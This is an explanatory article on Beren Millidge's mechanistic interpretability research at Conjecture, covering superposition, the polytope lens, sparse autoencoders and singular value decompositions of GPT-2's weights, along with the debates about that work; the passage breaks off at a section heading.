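# Beren Millidge's interpretability research at Conjecture

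## Conjecture's interpretability team and the problem it worked on

Beren Millidge is a machine learning researcher who was Head of Research at Conjecture, a London company working on AI alignment, from September 2022 to May 2023. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. At Conjecture, Millidge worked mostly on mechanistic interpretability, which means explaining what a trained neural network computes by examining its weights and the numbers that pass through it. His background was in computational neuroscience, and at Oxford he had worked on predictive coding, a theory in which the brain learns by correcting its own predictions. According to his CV, he managed four full-time researchers and two interns at Conjecture, left to co-found Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and two months later left to co-found Zyphra, an AI company in Palo Alto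 where he is chief scientist.

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour started Conjecture in March 2022 with five employees. Most of the founders and early staff came from independent research or from EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built some of the first open large language models. Conjecture (2022) announced itself that April as a venture-backed for-profit company, a structure it expected to bring in money quickly and leave its researchers the most freedom.

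Interpretability was one of Conjecture's several lines of work. A conceptual group studied how to think about language models, and its best-known work was "Simulators", a post that treats a GPT-like model as a simulator of many different text-producing characters. An epistemology group studied why alignment is hard and how a field should approach such a problem. Refine, an incubator, took in five independent researchers to develop their own agendas. In its launch announcement, Conjecture promised that its interpretability research would focus less on tracing individual circuits (small groups of connected neurons) and more on insights that would carry over to models with many billions of parameters. Its examples included locating and editing facts inside a language model, and training one model to label the parts of another. In practice, the team spent much of its first year on the more basic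 question of what those parts are.

### Inside a transformer

These networks are mostly transformers, the type behind GPT-2 and nearly all later language models. A transformer language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It first gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. In GPT-2 medium, which OpenAI released in 2019, the list has 1,024 entries. This vector, called the token's residual stream, passes through a stack of blocks (24 in GPT-2 medium), each of which computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. The unembedding matrix then turns the final vector into a score for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, and those scores set the probabilities for the next token.

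Each block has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which move information from one token to another. Let x be the current token's residual stream and y an earlier token's. Apart from some rescaling and constant terms, a head multiplies x by a query matrix Q and y by a key matrix K, and takes the dot product of the results, (Qx)·(Ky). The higher this score is relative to the other tokens' scores, the more the head attends to y. The head then multiplies y by a value matrix V and an output matrix O, and adds the result, OVy, weighted by the attention, to the current token's stream.

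Q works only together with K, and V only with O, so researchers treat each pair as one object. The product QᵀK is the QK circuit, which determines which tokens the head attends to. The product OV is the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes into the residual stream. In GPT-2 medium both are 1,024 by 1,024 matrices, but each passes its input through only 64 numbers, so one head can write in at most 64 independent directions.

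The second part of the block is the MLP layer, which processes each token's vector separately. An input matrix expands the vector from 1,024 numbers to 4,096. A nonlinear function then acts on each number individually, roughly keeping positive values and suppressing negative ones, and an output matrix reduces the result to 1,024 numbers. The 4,096 numbers in the middle are the layer's neurons.

### Why single neurons make poor units

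Neurons look like the natural place to start. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so a network could easily keep one feature in each. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is about fire". If networks did this, an investigator could label the neurons to find out which features the model represents.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. When such a neuron is active, researchers can't tell from that neuron alone which feature is present, so they can't explain how one layer builds its features from those of the previous layer.

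The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles, and the network can use these to store the features. For example, two neurons can represent three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart in the plane. Each feature is read by projecting the activation onto its direction. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, its reading is 1 and the other two are −0.5, which a nonlinearity that cuts off negative values sets to zero, so all three readings are correct. If two features are present at once, each with strength 1, they interfere and both readings drop to 0.5.

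Superposition is therefore useful when features are sparse, meaning that few of them occur together. Text fits this condition, since a given passage is about very few of the things text can be about. But superposition makes neurons harder to interpret. In the example, each of the two neurons has to respond to at least two of the three features, however the feature directions are rotated.

Researchers at Anthropic showed superposition in small artificial networks in September 2022. Two months later, Lee Sharkey, Black and Millidge summarised the state of the field in Conjecture's *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (2022), after talks with researchers at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research. They found Anthropic's case compelling and wrote that a solution would make it possible to list every feature a network represents, including those in superposition. An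 auditor with such a list could make statements of the form "for all features in the neural network, none violate rule X". Anthropic's researchers called this hope enumerative safety.

They also described three approaches that Anthropic had proposed. The first was to train networks that have no superposition. The second was to leave the network unchanged and search for a set of directions, more numerous than the dimensions, such that each activation is a sum of only a few of them. The third was to alter the network just enough to make that search easier. Researchers disagreed about how central and how tractable the problem was.

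The three authors thought that even a full solution might not be enough. The routes above assume that features are directions, but a network could give different meanings to vectors that point the same way and differ in length. An auditor who checked only directions might then pass an unsafe model. Researchers also disagreed about how tidy the insides of a large model are. Some expected clearly identifiable features and circuits, others expected a dense compression of correlations that no list of human concepts would capture, and most expected something in between.

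In the overview, Conjecture also sensibly argued that the field "can and should" hold itself to a higher standard of evidence than biology does, because experiments on neural networks are cheaper and more exact than experiments on animals. It also wanted researchers to have a shared set of open models to study, much as biologists have the fruit fly and the mouse. The set would include models of several sizes, with repeated training runs and saved checkpoints.

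### What the team published

The main outputs connected with Millidge came out within six months, nearly all as posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research.

- **September and November 2022.** *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, first a post and then a preprint, proposes regions of activation space as units in place of neurons. Black, Sharkey and colleagues number eleven. Black and Sharkey are equal first authors, Millidge is ninth, and the company's other two founders, Alfour and Leahy, come last.
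- **16 November 2022.** The overview of themes in the field, by Sharkey, Black and Millidge.
- **Late November 2022.** *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices are Highly Interpretable*, by Millidge and Black, which looks for meaningful directions in the weights alone, without running the model on any text. Black wrote that it was mostly Millidge's work.
- **December 2022.** *Taking Features Out of Superposition with Sparse Autoencoders*, an interim report by Sharkey, Dan Braun and Millidge on the second of Anthropic's routes. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a long list of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them.
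- **January and February 2023.** Two posts of basic facts about language models, a line that Millidge led. The first concerns the statistics of weights and activations in finished models, and the second how such statistics change during training.

Millidge joined the month the polytope post appeared. The team had already spent a long time revising it, so most of that project probably predates him. The singular value work and the basic facts are a better guide to his own interests.

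These pieces do not form a single theory. The polytope paper questions whether directions are enough, while the singular value post takes them as given. When a reader of the post pointed out the conflict, the reply was that the team was not committed to any one view and was trying many.

### The retrospective and the turn to fast publication

On 23 November 2022 the company's leaders published a harsh assessment of their first eight months. Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022), in *Conjecture*, wrote that "most of our efforts to date have not made meaningful progress" on alignment. Their research had not produced new methods that made networks more interpretable, and their attempts at coordination had not slowed the growth of AI capabilities relative to safety.

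Conjecture judged interpretability results by whether they gave researchers something concrete to do differently, and by that test it rated the practical value of polytopes as negligible. It was nearly as critical of its other groups' work. "Simulators" was popular, but experienced researchers who had their own intuitions about such models had not found it helpful. The epistemology work had mostly pointed to the hard problem without reducing it. Refine had brought people into the field but had not produced the radically different agendas it was meant to, and the company did not plan another cohort.

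Leahy and colleagues thought part of the problem was method. The interpretability team had spent too much time polishing the polytope project, and the company had spent months making its research legible to funders. They also admitted that they had not wanted to embarrass themselves. From then on, the researchers would replace deep dives with much shorter cycles and publish sooner, accepting that some of the results would be imperfect or "even stupid". The new openness did not extend to infohazards, meaning information that could do harm if it spread, which were still covered by a binding internal policy.

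The leaders reported in the retrospective that the interpretability team had learned more in the previous two months than in the six before. Those two months were Millidge's first at the company, though the leaders credited the change of method and did not single anyone out.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, agreed in a comment that nothing Conjecture had done addressed the core difficulty of alignment, and strongly supported the new policy. He thought the field had many results that a person could find in a day and write up as a rough post. Academics have reason to hold such results back, since a rival who publishes first can make their work much harder to publish. A company outside academia is largely free of that pressure. The singular value post, the autoencoder report and the basic facts all came out under this policy, as write-ups of short projects rather than finished studies.

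### The critique of June 2023

Seven months later, two anonymous critics, writing as members of the AI safety community, published a long public attack on the company. Much of it concerned Leahy's conduct and the company's funding and growth, but they also judged most of Conjecture's public research output to be of low quality. They said that the posts had unclear assumptions and did not state confidence levels, that the evidence often looked cherry-picked, and that isolated observations were not followed up or tested in other settings. They doubted that all of Conjecture's research combined would meet the bar for a workshop paper, which is lower than that for a conference paper. They contrasted this output with the roughly $10 million invested in the company and its staff of at least 22.

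The critics also found many of the posts hard to understand, and thought that too low a bar for publishing let weak results dilute the field. The leaders, in their retrospective, thought they had polished their work too much. The critics recommended internal peer review and theories that experiments could test.

Conjecture called the document a "hit piece" and declined to answer it line by line, saying that it relied on private conversations and attacked outdated strategies. The company did write that "we agree that our research output has been weak", and pointed to its own retrospective. A commenter who had never worked there defended the research more fully, arguing that most of the posts were labelled preliminary and should not be held to a conference standard, and that a team seeking a rare large success should expect many misses. The commenter knew several independent researchers who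 had changed direction because of the singular value and sparse coding posts. The critics welcomed that information but replied that a funder also has to consider the cost of the misses.

The critique seems stronger against the company than against Millidge's own work. It examines "Simulators", the polytope post and the infohazard policy, but mentions the singular value and autoencoder posts only in a list of outputs. Its complaint about missing follow-up still applies to those posts, and by June 2023 most of the team that might have answered it had left.

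### After the turn to cognitive emulation

On 25 February 2023, Conjecture named "cognitive emulation" as its new primary research direction, in an announcement reproduced by Longterm Wiki. It planned to build systems that reason in human-like steps, so that people could predict the limits of what they do. The company considered this a far simpler goal than building an aligned general intelligence, and a useful step towards it. Interpreting existing models was no longer central, and many of the interpretability researchers left, including Millidge in May and Sharkey. By 2025 Sharkey was at Apollo Research, where he led *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field with co-authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere.

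Conjecture itself moved towards software. On its product page *Tactics*, the company offered a programming tool as "the foundation of Cognitive Emulation" and promised that users could review every step of a process. In December 2024 it published a roadmap for what it now called cognitive software. According to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, Leahy announced in March 2026 that the Conjecture chapter was closing. He now runs the American side of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI.

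## Two proposals for the basic units of a network: polytopes and sparse features

Millidge co-wrote but did not lead the polytope paper and the sparse autoencoder report. Both proposed replacing the neuron as the unit of interpretation, the first with regions of activation space and the second with a long list of directions.

### How neurons cut activation space into polytopes

Black and colleagues began with a weakness in the idea that features are directions. If a vector's direction determines its meaning and its length determines only the strength, then lengthening the vector should not change what it means. But when they scaled up the hidden activations that a picture of a cougar produces in InceptionV1, the network began to classify the picture as a cheetah. This could not happen in a purely linear network, because all the class scores would grow by the same factor.

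The ReLU, the simplest common nonlinearity, leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Each ReLU neuron therefore splits the space of inputs along a flat boundary, and is on at one side and off at the other. The neuron's weights set the boundary's tilt, and its bias sets the position. Together, many neurons cut the space into convex regions called polytopes. Inside a polytope no neuron switches on or off, so the layer acts as one affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant.

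Suppose a layer has two inputs and two neurons, where neuron 1 outputs max(0, x1) and neuron 2 outputs max(0, x2 − 1). The boundaries x1 = 0 and x2 = 1 divide the input space into four polytopes. The input (1, 0.5) switches on only neuron 1, and the output is (1, 0). Tripling the input to (3, 1.5) also switches on neuron 2, and the output is (3, 0.5). This changes the direction of the output even though the input's direction stays the same, so a later layer could read a different feature from the output.

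Black and colleagues labelled each polytope with a spline code, which has a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. In the example, the first input has code 10 and the tripled one has code 11. A code can cover several layers, in which case it also records the path an input takes through the network. GPT-2's neurons use a smoother function than the ReLU, so the boundaries between polytopes are less sharp, but the idea is much the same.

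The number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so nobody could study them one by one. But the codes of two polytopes that share a boundary differ in a single digit, and unless the corresponding neuron has unusually large weights, the network transforms inputs on either side almost identically. Millidge and his coauthors therefore proposed treating groups of neighbouring polytopes as the network's features. They expected directions to keep their meaning within one polytope, which is only roughly true. In the example, (6, 3) also has code 11, but its output is (6, 2), which points in a different direction from (3, 0.5) because of the constant term.

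### Three predictions and their tests

The authors drew three predictions from this picture and tested them on InceptionV1 and, for the first, also on GPT2-small, the smallest GPT-2 model.

They predicted that a direction with several meanings passes through several regions with one meaning each. To find such regions, they ran a clustering algorithm on activations, and most of the clusters had a single meaning. Some clusters in InceptionV1 corresponded to particular kinds of animal, and some in GPT2-small corresponded to strings of DNA letters or specific emotional states. Clustering the spline codes also worked, although a code records only which neurons are on, not how strongly. One cluster from an early layer grouped "http" with "https", and one from a later layer grouped different terms for the patients in a medical trial.

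For the next check, the authors used non-negative matrix factorisation to find 64 directions in layer 4 of GPT2-small. This method looks for a small set of directions that approximate the data well when added together, without any subtraction. On a strong version of the polytope view, even these directions should change meaning along their length as they cross from one polytope to the next. Instead they were largely monosemantic, and so were directions found the same way in InceptionV1. The authors accepted that both networks use directions as features to some extent.

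A reader on the Alignment Forum thought the clustering was also weaker evidence than it looked, because a network would be expected to give similar inputs similar activations. Strong evidence would be a single polysemantic direction along which the examples fall into separate bands, each with its own meaning. Clusters of whole activation vectors do not show that.

The second prediction was that boundaries lie more densely between images of different classes than between images of the same class. For each pair of images, the authors counted the neurons whose state differed and divided by the distance between the two activations, since images of different classes also tend to be further apart. Density was lower within classes (t = −14.7), and the gap widened in layers closer to the output. An untrained network showed no gap. The effect is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small,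 as the authors said.

The third prediction, about the scaling puzzle, was that the classification would change where the scaled activation crosses a dense band of boundaries. The authors found a dense band about halfway between the activation and the origin, so an activation reaches it when scaled down. The band appeared in every direction they tried, including random ones, but only in trained networks. When they scaled activations up, the boundaries became sparser, but the predicted class still changed many times. Polytope boundaries therefore seem to mark only the lower end of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning. The theory did not explain the change at the upper end, where the cougar became a cheetah.

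### Objections to polytopes

Transformers pose a further difficulty because a step called LayerNorm rescales the residual stream to a standard length before every attention and MLP layer. In the example above, (1, 0.5) and (3, 1.5) would reach the neurons as the same vector. A forum reader argued that this should push a network strongly towards meaningful directions, since the network could hardly control which polytope a rescaled vector lands in. The authors found this reasonable but replied that a network can have both meaningful directions and meaningful polytopes. For instance, if every boundary passes through the origin, each polytope is an endless cone and is in effect a direction. They thought polytopes mattered only for what a purely linear account leaves out.

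The reader answered that every ReLU network has polytopes, even one with random weights, so the mathematics alone cannot show that they are a natural way to understand a trained network. The reader added that the directions view allows for nonlinearity, because it holds that the nonlinear steps turn one set of meaningful directions into another. The best evidence against the first point is that two of the effects appeared in trained networks but not in untrained ones. Both effects are modest, however, and neither explains anything the network does.

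A later post, *Because of LayerNorm, Directions in GPT-2 MLP Layers are Monosemantic*, worked through the LayerNorm argument. For any single MLP layer, all vectors that point in the same direction get the same affine map, whatever their length. The post uses "monosemantic" only in this narrow sense, not to mean that a person could name one meaning for the direction. The result also applies only to a direction on its own, because adding a second feature changes the vector's direction and can move it across a polytope boundary. LayerNorm removes the scaling problem within a layer, but polytopes could still matter when features combine.

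The practical objection was that nobody knew how to break a region down into separate features. A small region might stand for a duck on a sunny day, and clustering offers no way to separate the duck from the sunshine. When a reader raised this, the authors called it one of the major questions to answer before polytopes could be really useful. They suggested looking for directions among the spline codes, but expected these to interfere with one another. In the paper, they asked whether the gains justified the extra complexity and answered, "we're not sure". The harsher verdict in Conjecture's retrospective, that polytopes had negligible practical value, seems fair, since the authors had found a real problem with the directions view but no method for solving it.

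### The sparse autoencoder report

In December, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge returned to directions as the basic units of a network. Most standard methods find at most as many directions as there are dimensions, which is too few for features in superposition. They tried one of the simplest versions of sparse coding, a family of methods from the 1990s that can find more.

Their sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector x of h numbers and computes J coefficients, c = ReLU(Wx + b). It then rebuilds the vector as Dc. The J columns of D are the dictionary, in which each entry is a direction of length 1, and c gives the amount of each entry to add. Training adjusts W, b and D to minimise

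loss = (1/h)‖x − Dc‖² + (α/J)(|c₁| + … + |c_J|)

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The sum of coefficients is the L1 penalty, which increases with each active entry and so drives most coefficients to zero. The number α sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. The entries have a fixed length because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the penalty by using long entries with tiny coefficients.

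No one knows the true features of a real network, so the authors first tested the method on artificial data. They drew 512 random directions in a space of 256 dimensions and made each data point by adding about five of them at random strengths. Some features were more common than others. To score a dictionary, they found the entry most similar to each true feature and averaged these similarities, a measure called mean max cosine similarity:

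MMCS = (1/G) Σ_g max_j cos(D_j, F_g)

Here F_g is one of the G true features and D_j is a dictionary entry. A score of 1 means the dictionary contains every true feature, in any order. Duplicates and useless extra entries do not lower the score.

With α between roughly 0.03 and 0.3, the autoencoder recovered nearly all the features, and dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary still worked. The authors were slightly surprised that it found the right features, because it could have reconstructed the data well from the wrong directions, as it did when the penalty was too low. Readers pointed out that the test was fairly easy, with only two features per dimension.

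The researchers then trained autoencoders on the MLP layers of a small language model of their own, with six layers and a residual stream of width 256. Here they had to rely on two indirect signs of success. A dictionary that is too large should contain dead entries, which never activate, and two large enough dictionaries should agree, since there is only one correct set of features but many incorrect ones. But even a dictionary of 102,400 entries had no dead ones, and the average similarity between dictionaries never rose above about 0.4.

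One possible reading was that the model had over 100,000 features, more than 400 for each dimension of its residual stream. The authors heavily qualified this estimate and listed noise and incomplete training among the other explanations. If it was right, extracting the features of a large model might take more compute than training the model. This possibility made building models without superposition look more attractive to them.

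### The update and the replications

In a later review of the report, Sharkey regretted giving a specific number for the estimate, because many people had read too much into it, and strongly suspected that the autoencoders had been undertrained. He also called one choice in the loss "pretty silly". Dividing the penalty by J weakens the penalty on activity as the dictionary grows, so each dictionary size needs a new α. The authors had noticed that larger dictionaries needed larger penalties, but had treated this as a complication in the search for good settings. Logan Smith, a researcher on a follow-up project, traced it to the loss.

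In *Minor sparse coding update*, slides posted in April 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge reported work from January and February. They had shrunk the language model to a residual stream of width 16, with 64 neurons in each MLP layer, and made the artificial data harder, with eight features per dimension. The signs from the language model and the artificial data now looked much more alike. They tentatively estimated that one layer had between 512 and 1,024 features, or 32 to 64 per residual dimension, and thought that roughly 600 of them were easy to label.

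One entry responded to the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", and another to Greek letters. But in a random sample of 31 entries, the authors marked six as polysemantic or possibly so. An entry they did not mark responded to both the token "rational" and the concept of a terrorist.

Conjecture's code was proprietary, so outside researchers had to rebuild the method. *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, posted in June 2023, reproduced the results on artificial data and released open code. Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and Adam Shai had also replicated the results. The recovery of known features is therefore the best-supported result in the report.

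### From an interim report to a standard tool

Two larger studies followed in the autumn of 2023. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that they were building on the Conjecture report. Sharkey supervised the project. They trained autoencoders mainly on the residual streams of two open models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. To score a feature, they had a language model describe it from sample texts and then use the description to predict where else the feature would activate.

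By this measure the dictionary features were far more interpretable than neurons, random directions or the output of two standard decomposition methods. The advantage shrank in deeper layers. By layer 4 of the smaller model, one of the standard methods did about as well, and in the final layer the dictionary features were little better than the alternatives. In a separate test, the researchers changed which name a model predicted at the end of a sentence by editing fewer dictionary features than principal components. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, published the work as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024). The work descended directly from Conjecture's research, which critics had doubted would be accepted even at a workshop.

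In *Towards Monosemanticity* (October 2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied a similar autoencoder to a one-layer transformer. They decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features and studied one dictionary of 4,096 features in detail. They trained on 8 billion activation vectors, compared with about 15 million in Conjecture's experiments, and found that more data made the features sharper. This fits Sharkey's suspicion about undertraining.

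Bricken and colleagues also weakened the case for the alternative that the Conjecture report had found attractive. They trained models without superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. Suppose a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features that each call for a different next token. If the neuron responds to only one feature, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to two, the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. The training objective thus rewards a neuron for mixing features even without superposition.

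Sharkey, the lead author, estimated that the report had moved the field forward by between 0.1 and 4 months. The range is wide and he was judging his own work, but a modest estimate seems right. Anthropic had already identified this approach in September 2022, and Bricken and colleagues described the earlier interim reports as independent work on the same idea. Sharkey also thought that the two parallel follow-ups partly vindicated Conjecture's policy of publishing quick, scrappy results, which he felt had been unduly criticised. He wrote that some of the policy's benefits show only after a longer period. The artificial-data result supports his view of the policy, but the same policy also led to the publication of the language model estimate, which Sharkey himself thought would have been better left out.

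### How researchers judge sparse autoencoders in 2025 and 2026

Sharkey's review also listed problems with the method itself. Autoencoders find directions that are easy to separate in the activations, which may not be the units the network uses. They do not explain how features interact. The L1 penalty makes them underestimate feature coefficients. For example, if a single coefficient x should equal 2 and the loss is (2 − x)² + x, the loss is lowest at x = 1.5.

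Later tests strengthened the first of these worries. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found broadly similar quality scores for autoencoders on trained transformers and on untrained ones with random weights. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues instead randomised either the autoencoder's feature directions or its activation patterns. These partly randomised autoencoders scored about as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), detecting concepts with a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and editing a model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). Korznikov and colleagues concluded that the usual measures cannot establish that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

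Some measures are better at distinguishing trained autoencoders from random baselines. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) used images that people had labelled with concepts, and several of its scores dropped sharply when untrained autoencoders or random activations replaced trained autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues set a harder test, because their baselines were only partly random. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) returned to the Conjecture report's approach of using artificial data whose true features are known. Its data can contain hundreds of thousands of features, including hierarchies such as animal, dog and poodle.

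Sparse autoencoders have a mixed record in applied work. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tested interpretability methods on models trained to have hidden quirks. It left sparse autoencoders out of its main results because noise swamped most of the signal on prompts unrelated to the quirk. But Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still called them "a valuable tool" and presented a new variant.

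The larger hope of enumerative safety, which depended on a complete list of a model's features, has faded. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems more directly relevant to safety. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic from decomposing whole networks towards monitoring models and investigating misbehaviour. Anthropic also has newer ways to read activations. For example, natural language autoencoders (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replace the dictionary with a written description, from which a second model rebuilds the activation.

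*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* goes further and questions the problem that both Conjecture projects set out to solve. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that InceptionV1's neurons were confusing because of flaws in the architecture and weak tools, not superposition. With ordinary improvements to the architecture and the same model size and training data, he finds that 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. He offers his explanation as a working hypothesis. If it holds for language models too, researchers could study neurons directly and would have less need for polytopes or learned dictionaries.

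Sharkey has moved on as well, to a method that decomposes a network's parameters instead of its activations. In a 2025 forum exchange, Sharkey agreed with a reader who called it the most exciting interpretability research since sparse autoencoders, if it can be made more robust and scaled up.

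## Reading a transformer's weights with the singular value decomposition

Millidge's main project at Conjecture also started from a network's parameters. He and Black reported that GPT-2's weight matrices break down into directions, most of which have a recognisable theme, such as newspapers or fire.

### From a matrix to a list of tokens

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix M as a sum of simple terms:

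M = S₁u₁v₁ᵀ + S₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here each vᵢ is an input direction, each uᵢ is an output direction, and each Sᵢ is a non-negative number called a singular value. When M multiplies a vector x, term i measures how far x extends along vᵢ, multiplies the result by Sᵢ, and adds that amount of uᵢ to the output. The directions all have length 1, and the input directions are at right angles to one another, as are the output directions. By convention, the terms are listed from the largest singular value to the smallest, so the first terms stretch their inputs the most.

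Millidge and Black decomposed the OV circuit of each attention head and both matrices of each MLP layer. From each matrix they took the singular vectors in the residual stream's space, which are the directions that an OV circuit or MLP output matrix writes and that an MLP input matrix reads. Each vector has as many entries as the residual stream, so the unembedding matrix can turn it into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens show what the direction is about.

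For example, take a residual stream with two dimensions and M = diag(3, 1), which triples the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. Its first term has S₁ = 3 and u₁ = v₁ = (1, 0), and its second has S₂ = 1 and u₂ = v₂ = (0, 1). Suppose the token vectors are (1, 0) for "fire", (0.9, 0.1) for "flame", (−1, 0) for "ice" and (0, 1) for "table". Their dot products with u₁ are 1 for fire, 0.9 for flame, 0 for table and −1 for ice. The first direction is therefore about fire, with ice at the opposite end. Reversing the signs of both u₁ and v₁ leaves the term unchanged, so the choice of positive end is arbitrary and an investigator should read the tokens at both ends.

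Subtracting the first term leaves diag(0, 1). Before the subtraction, M maps the input (1, 1) to (3, 1), so fire scores 3 and table scores 1. Afterwards the output is (0, 1), so fire scores 0 and table still scores 1. Ice's score also changes, from −3 to 0, because the subtraction removes the whole axis.

Earlier work had already read weights through the vocabulary. Geva and colleagues had shown that the vector an MLP neuron writes into the residual stream can favour related tokens. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to all of a transformer's weights in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, working mainly with GPT-2 medium and reading MLP layers neuron by neuron. Millidge and Black tried the code and concluded that the headline examples were cherry-picked and that most neurons gave a jumble of topics. Their contribution was to read singular directions instead of neurons.

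For attention heads, the SVD has the further advantage of depending only on the product OV. Dar and colleagues could also split a head into one term for each of the 64 numbers that it passes its input through. But no nonlinearity acts on those numbers, so one could mix them arbitrarily in V and undo the mixing in O. This would change the individual terms without changing OV or what the head does.

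### What the directions in GPT-2 look like

The clearest examples came from layer 22 of GPT-2 medium, near the end of the network. One head there dealt with written culture and media, and its directions covered writing, recordings, newspapers and social media, especially Twitter. Another dealt with places, although one of its directions was about computer operating systems. A third had no overall theme but had separate directions for rain, animals and the undead, and an axis from fire to ice. A fourth gave mostly punctuation patterns and lists that the authors could not interpret.

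The strongest direction of a head was usually uninformative, with the most common tokens at one end and the rarest at the other. One list of rare tokens included "GoldMagikarp", which a reader later recognised as a token that hardly ever occurs. Davis Brown, who had earlier applied the SVD to image classifiers in *The SVD of Convolutional Weights* (2022), reported a similar pattern. The strongest direction in those networks tended to respond to fur or hair, which appear in many classes of image.

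Each MLP layer covered many unrelated topics, but its directions stayed meaningful further down the list than those of the attention heads. The MLP directions became hard to interpret by about the 100th. An OV circuit has only 64 directions, and they often became harder to interpret after about the 30th.

Millidge and Black also found progressively fewer themed directions in earlier layers, and from about layer 5 down, most directions were unreadable. Many of the early directions they could read concerned form more than meaning, such as adverbs ending in "-ly" or word fragments. *Traveling Words* (2023) repeated the analysis on OV circuits, using input as well as output directions, and found no interpretable heads in layer 0, one in layer 5 and a majority in layer 11.

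Millidge never got the method to work on QK circuits. He suspected that these circuits mostly handle syntax and position. An induction head, for instance, attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. It does this whatever the current token is, so a list of particular tokens could not describe it.

As a control, Millidge and Black applied the procedure to random matrices and found no themes, so the themes in trained weights are unlikely to be due to chance. But token vectors already cluster by topic, and trained weights might produce themed lists just because their directions align with those along which token vectors vary most. Random matrices lack this alignment, so the control cannot distinguish this explanation from the stronger claim that the network uses each direction as a unit.

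### Counting the interpretable directions

To quantify these impressions, the authors labelled by hand the first 40 directions of each of the 24 MLP input matrices in GPT-2 medium, 960 in total, which took about six hours. They accepted a direction if roughly 70 to 80% of its top tokens shared a theme, and rejected it if they clearly mixed several themes. The share of accepted directions rose almost steadily with depth.

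Labelling 50 directions for every OV circuit in the same model would have taken about 100 hours, so they used GPT-3. They prompted it to identify what most of the words in a list had in common, then used a separate verifier prompt to check whether the proposed answer was right. A direction counted as interpretable only if it passed both steps. They ran this test on the first 30 directions of each MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, medium and large. Overall, about 70 to 80% of the directions passed, with 40 to 50% passing in the early layers and 80 to 90% in the late ones.

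These percentages are rough because there were no correct labels to check against. The authors found their own labels debatable and sometimes preferred GPT-3's. GPT-3 also tended to label meaningless lists as if they had a theme. The authors used examples of lists without a theme and the verifier to counter this, but thought some bias remained. They did not report running the labeller on lists from random matrices, which would have measured how often it finds a theme where there is none.

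Labelling by hand and labelling with GPT-3 also gave different results. By hand, the share of interpretable directions was low for the strongest direction, highest in the middle of the list and lower again towards the end. With GPT-3 it stayed flat over all 30, and the authors called this "a major inconsistency". The prompt may be part of the cause. One of its worked examples described a list of very common words and punctuation marks as mostly prepositions, so GPT-3 learned to accept the kind of list that the human labellers rejected for the strongest direction. This would not explain why the share fell towards the end of the list only when people did the labelling.

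A later paper, *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026), has a better way to check labels. A language model describes a singular vector based on the 16 passages that activate it most, and the description is then tested on whether it separates 8 other activating passages from 20 random ones. A label with no real content should fail this test.

### Searching for a direction and deleting it

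Millidge and Black proposed two uses for the directions. One was to search the weights for a topic. The user enters some words, and the method converts them into a residual stream vector and returns every singular vector whose cosine similarity with the query exceeds 0.15. A set of fire words found the fire direction, along with directions for ice and rain, which had strongly negative similarities. The conversion loses a lot of information. Even a query made from a direction's own top tokens reached a similarity of only about 0.5 with that direction, and Millidge and Black did not know why.

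They hoped such searches could become a first line of defence against harmful behaviour, similar to static analysis, which checks a program's source code before anyone runs it.

The other use was editing the matrix by deleting a direction, which means subtracting its term, as in the example above. This takes a single calculation, whereas ROME, an earlier method for editing facts in a language model, searches for the right change by optimisation. On a prompt that strongly suggested the word "fire", deleting the fire direction lowered that word's probability much more than deleting other directions did, while deleting a direction about ice raised it.

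Deleting one direction still rarely changed the model's overall behavior. Millidge explained that many layers do similar processing at once, and all of them add to the same residual stream. If five heads each add 3 to the score for "fire", deleting the direction from one head lowers the total only from 15 to 12, and "fire" may remain the top prediction. He and Black thought a reliable edit would need coordinated changes in several places, which they had not yet developed.

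### Objections and replies

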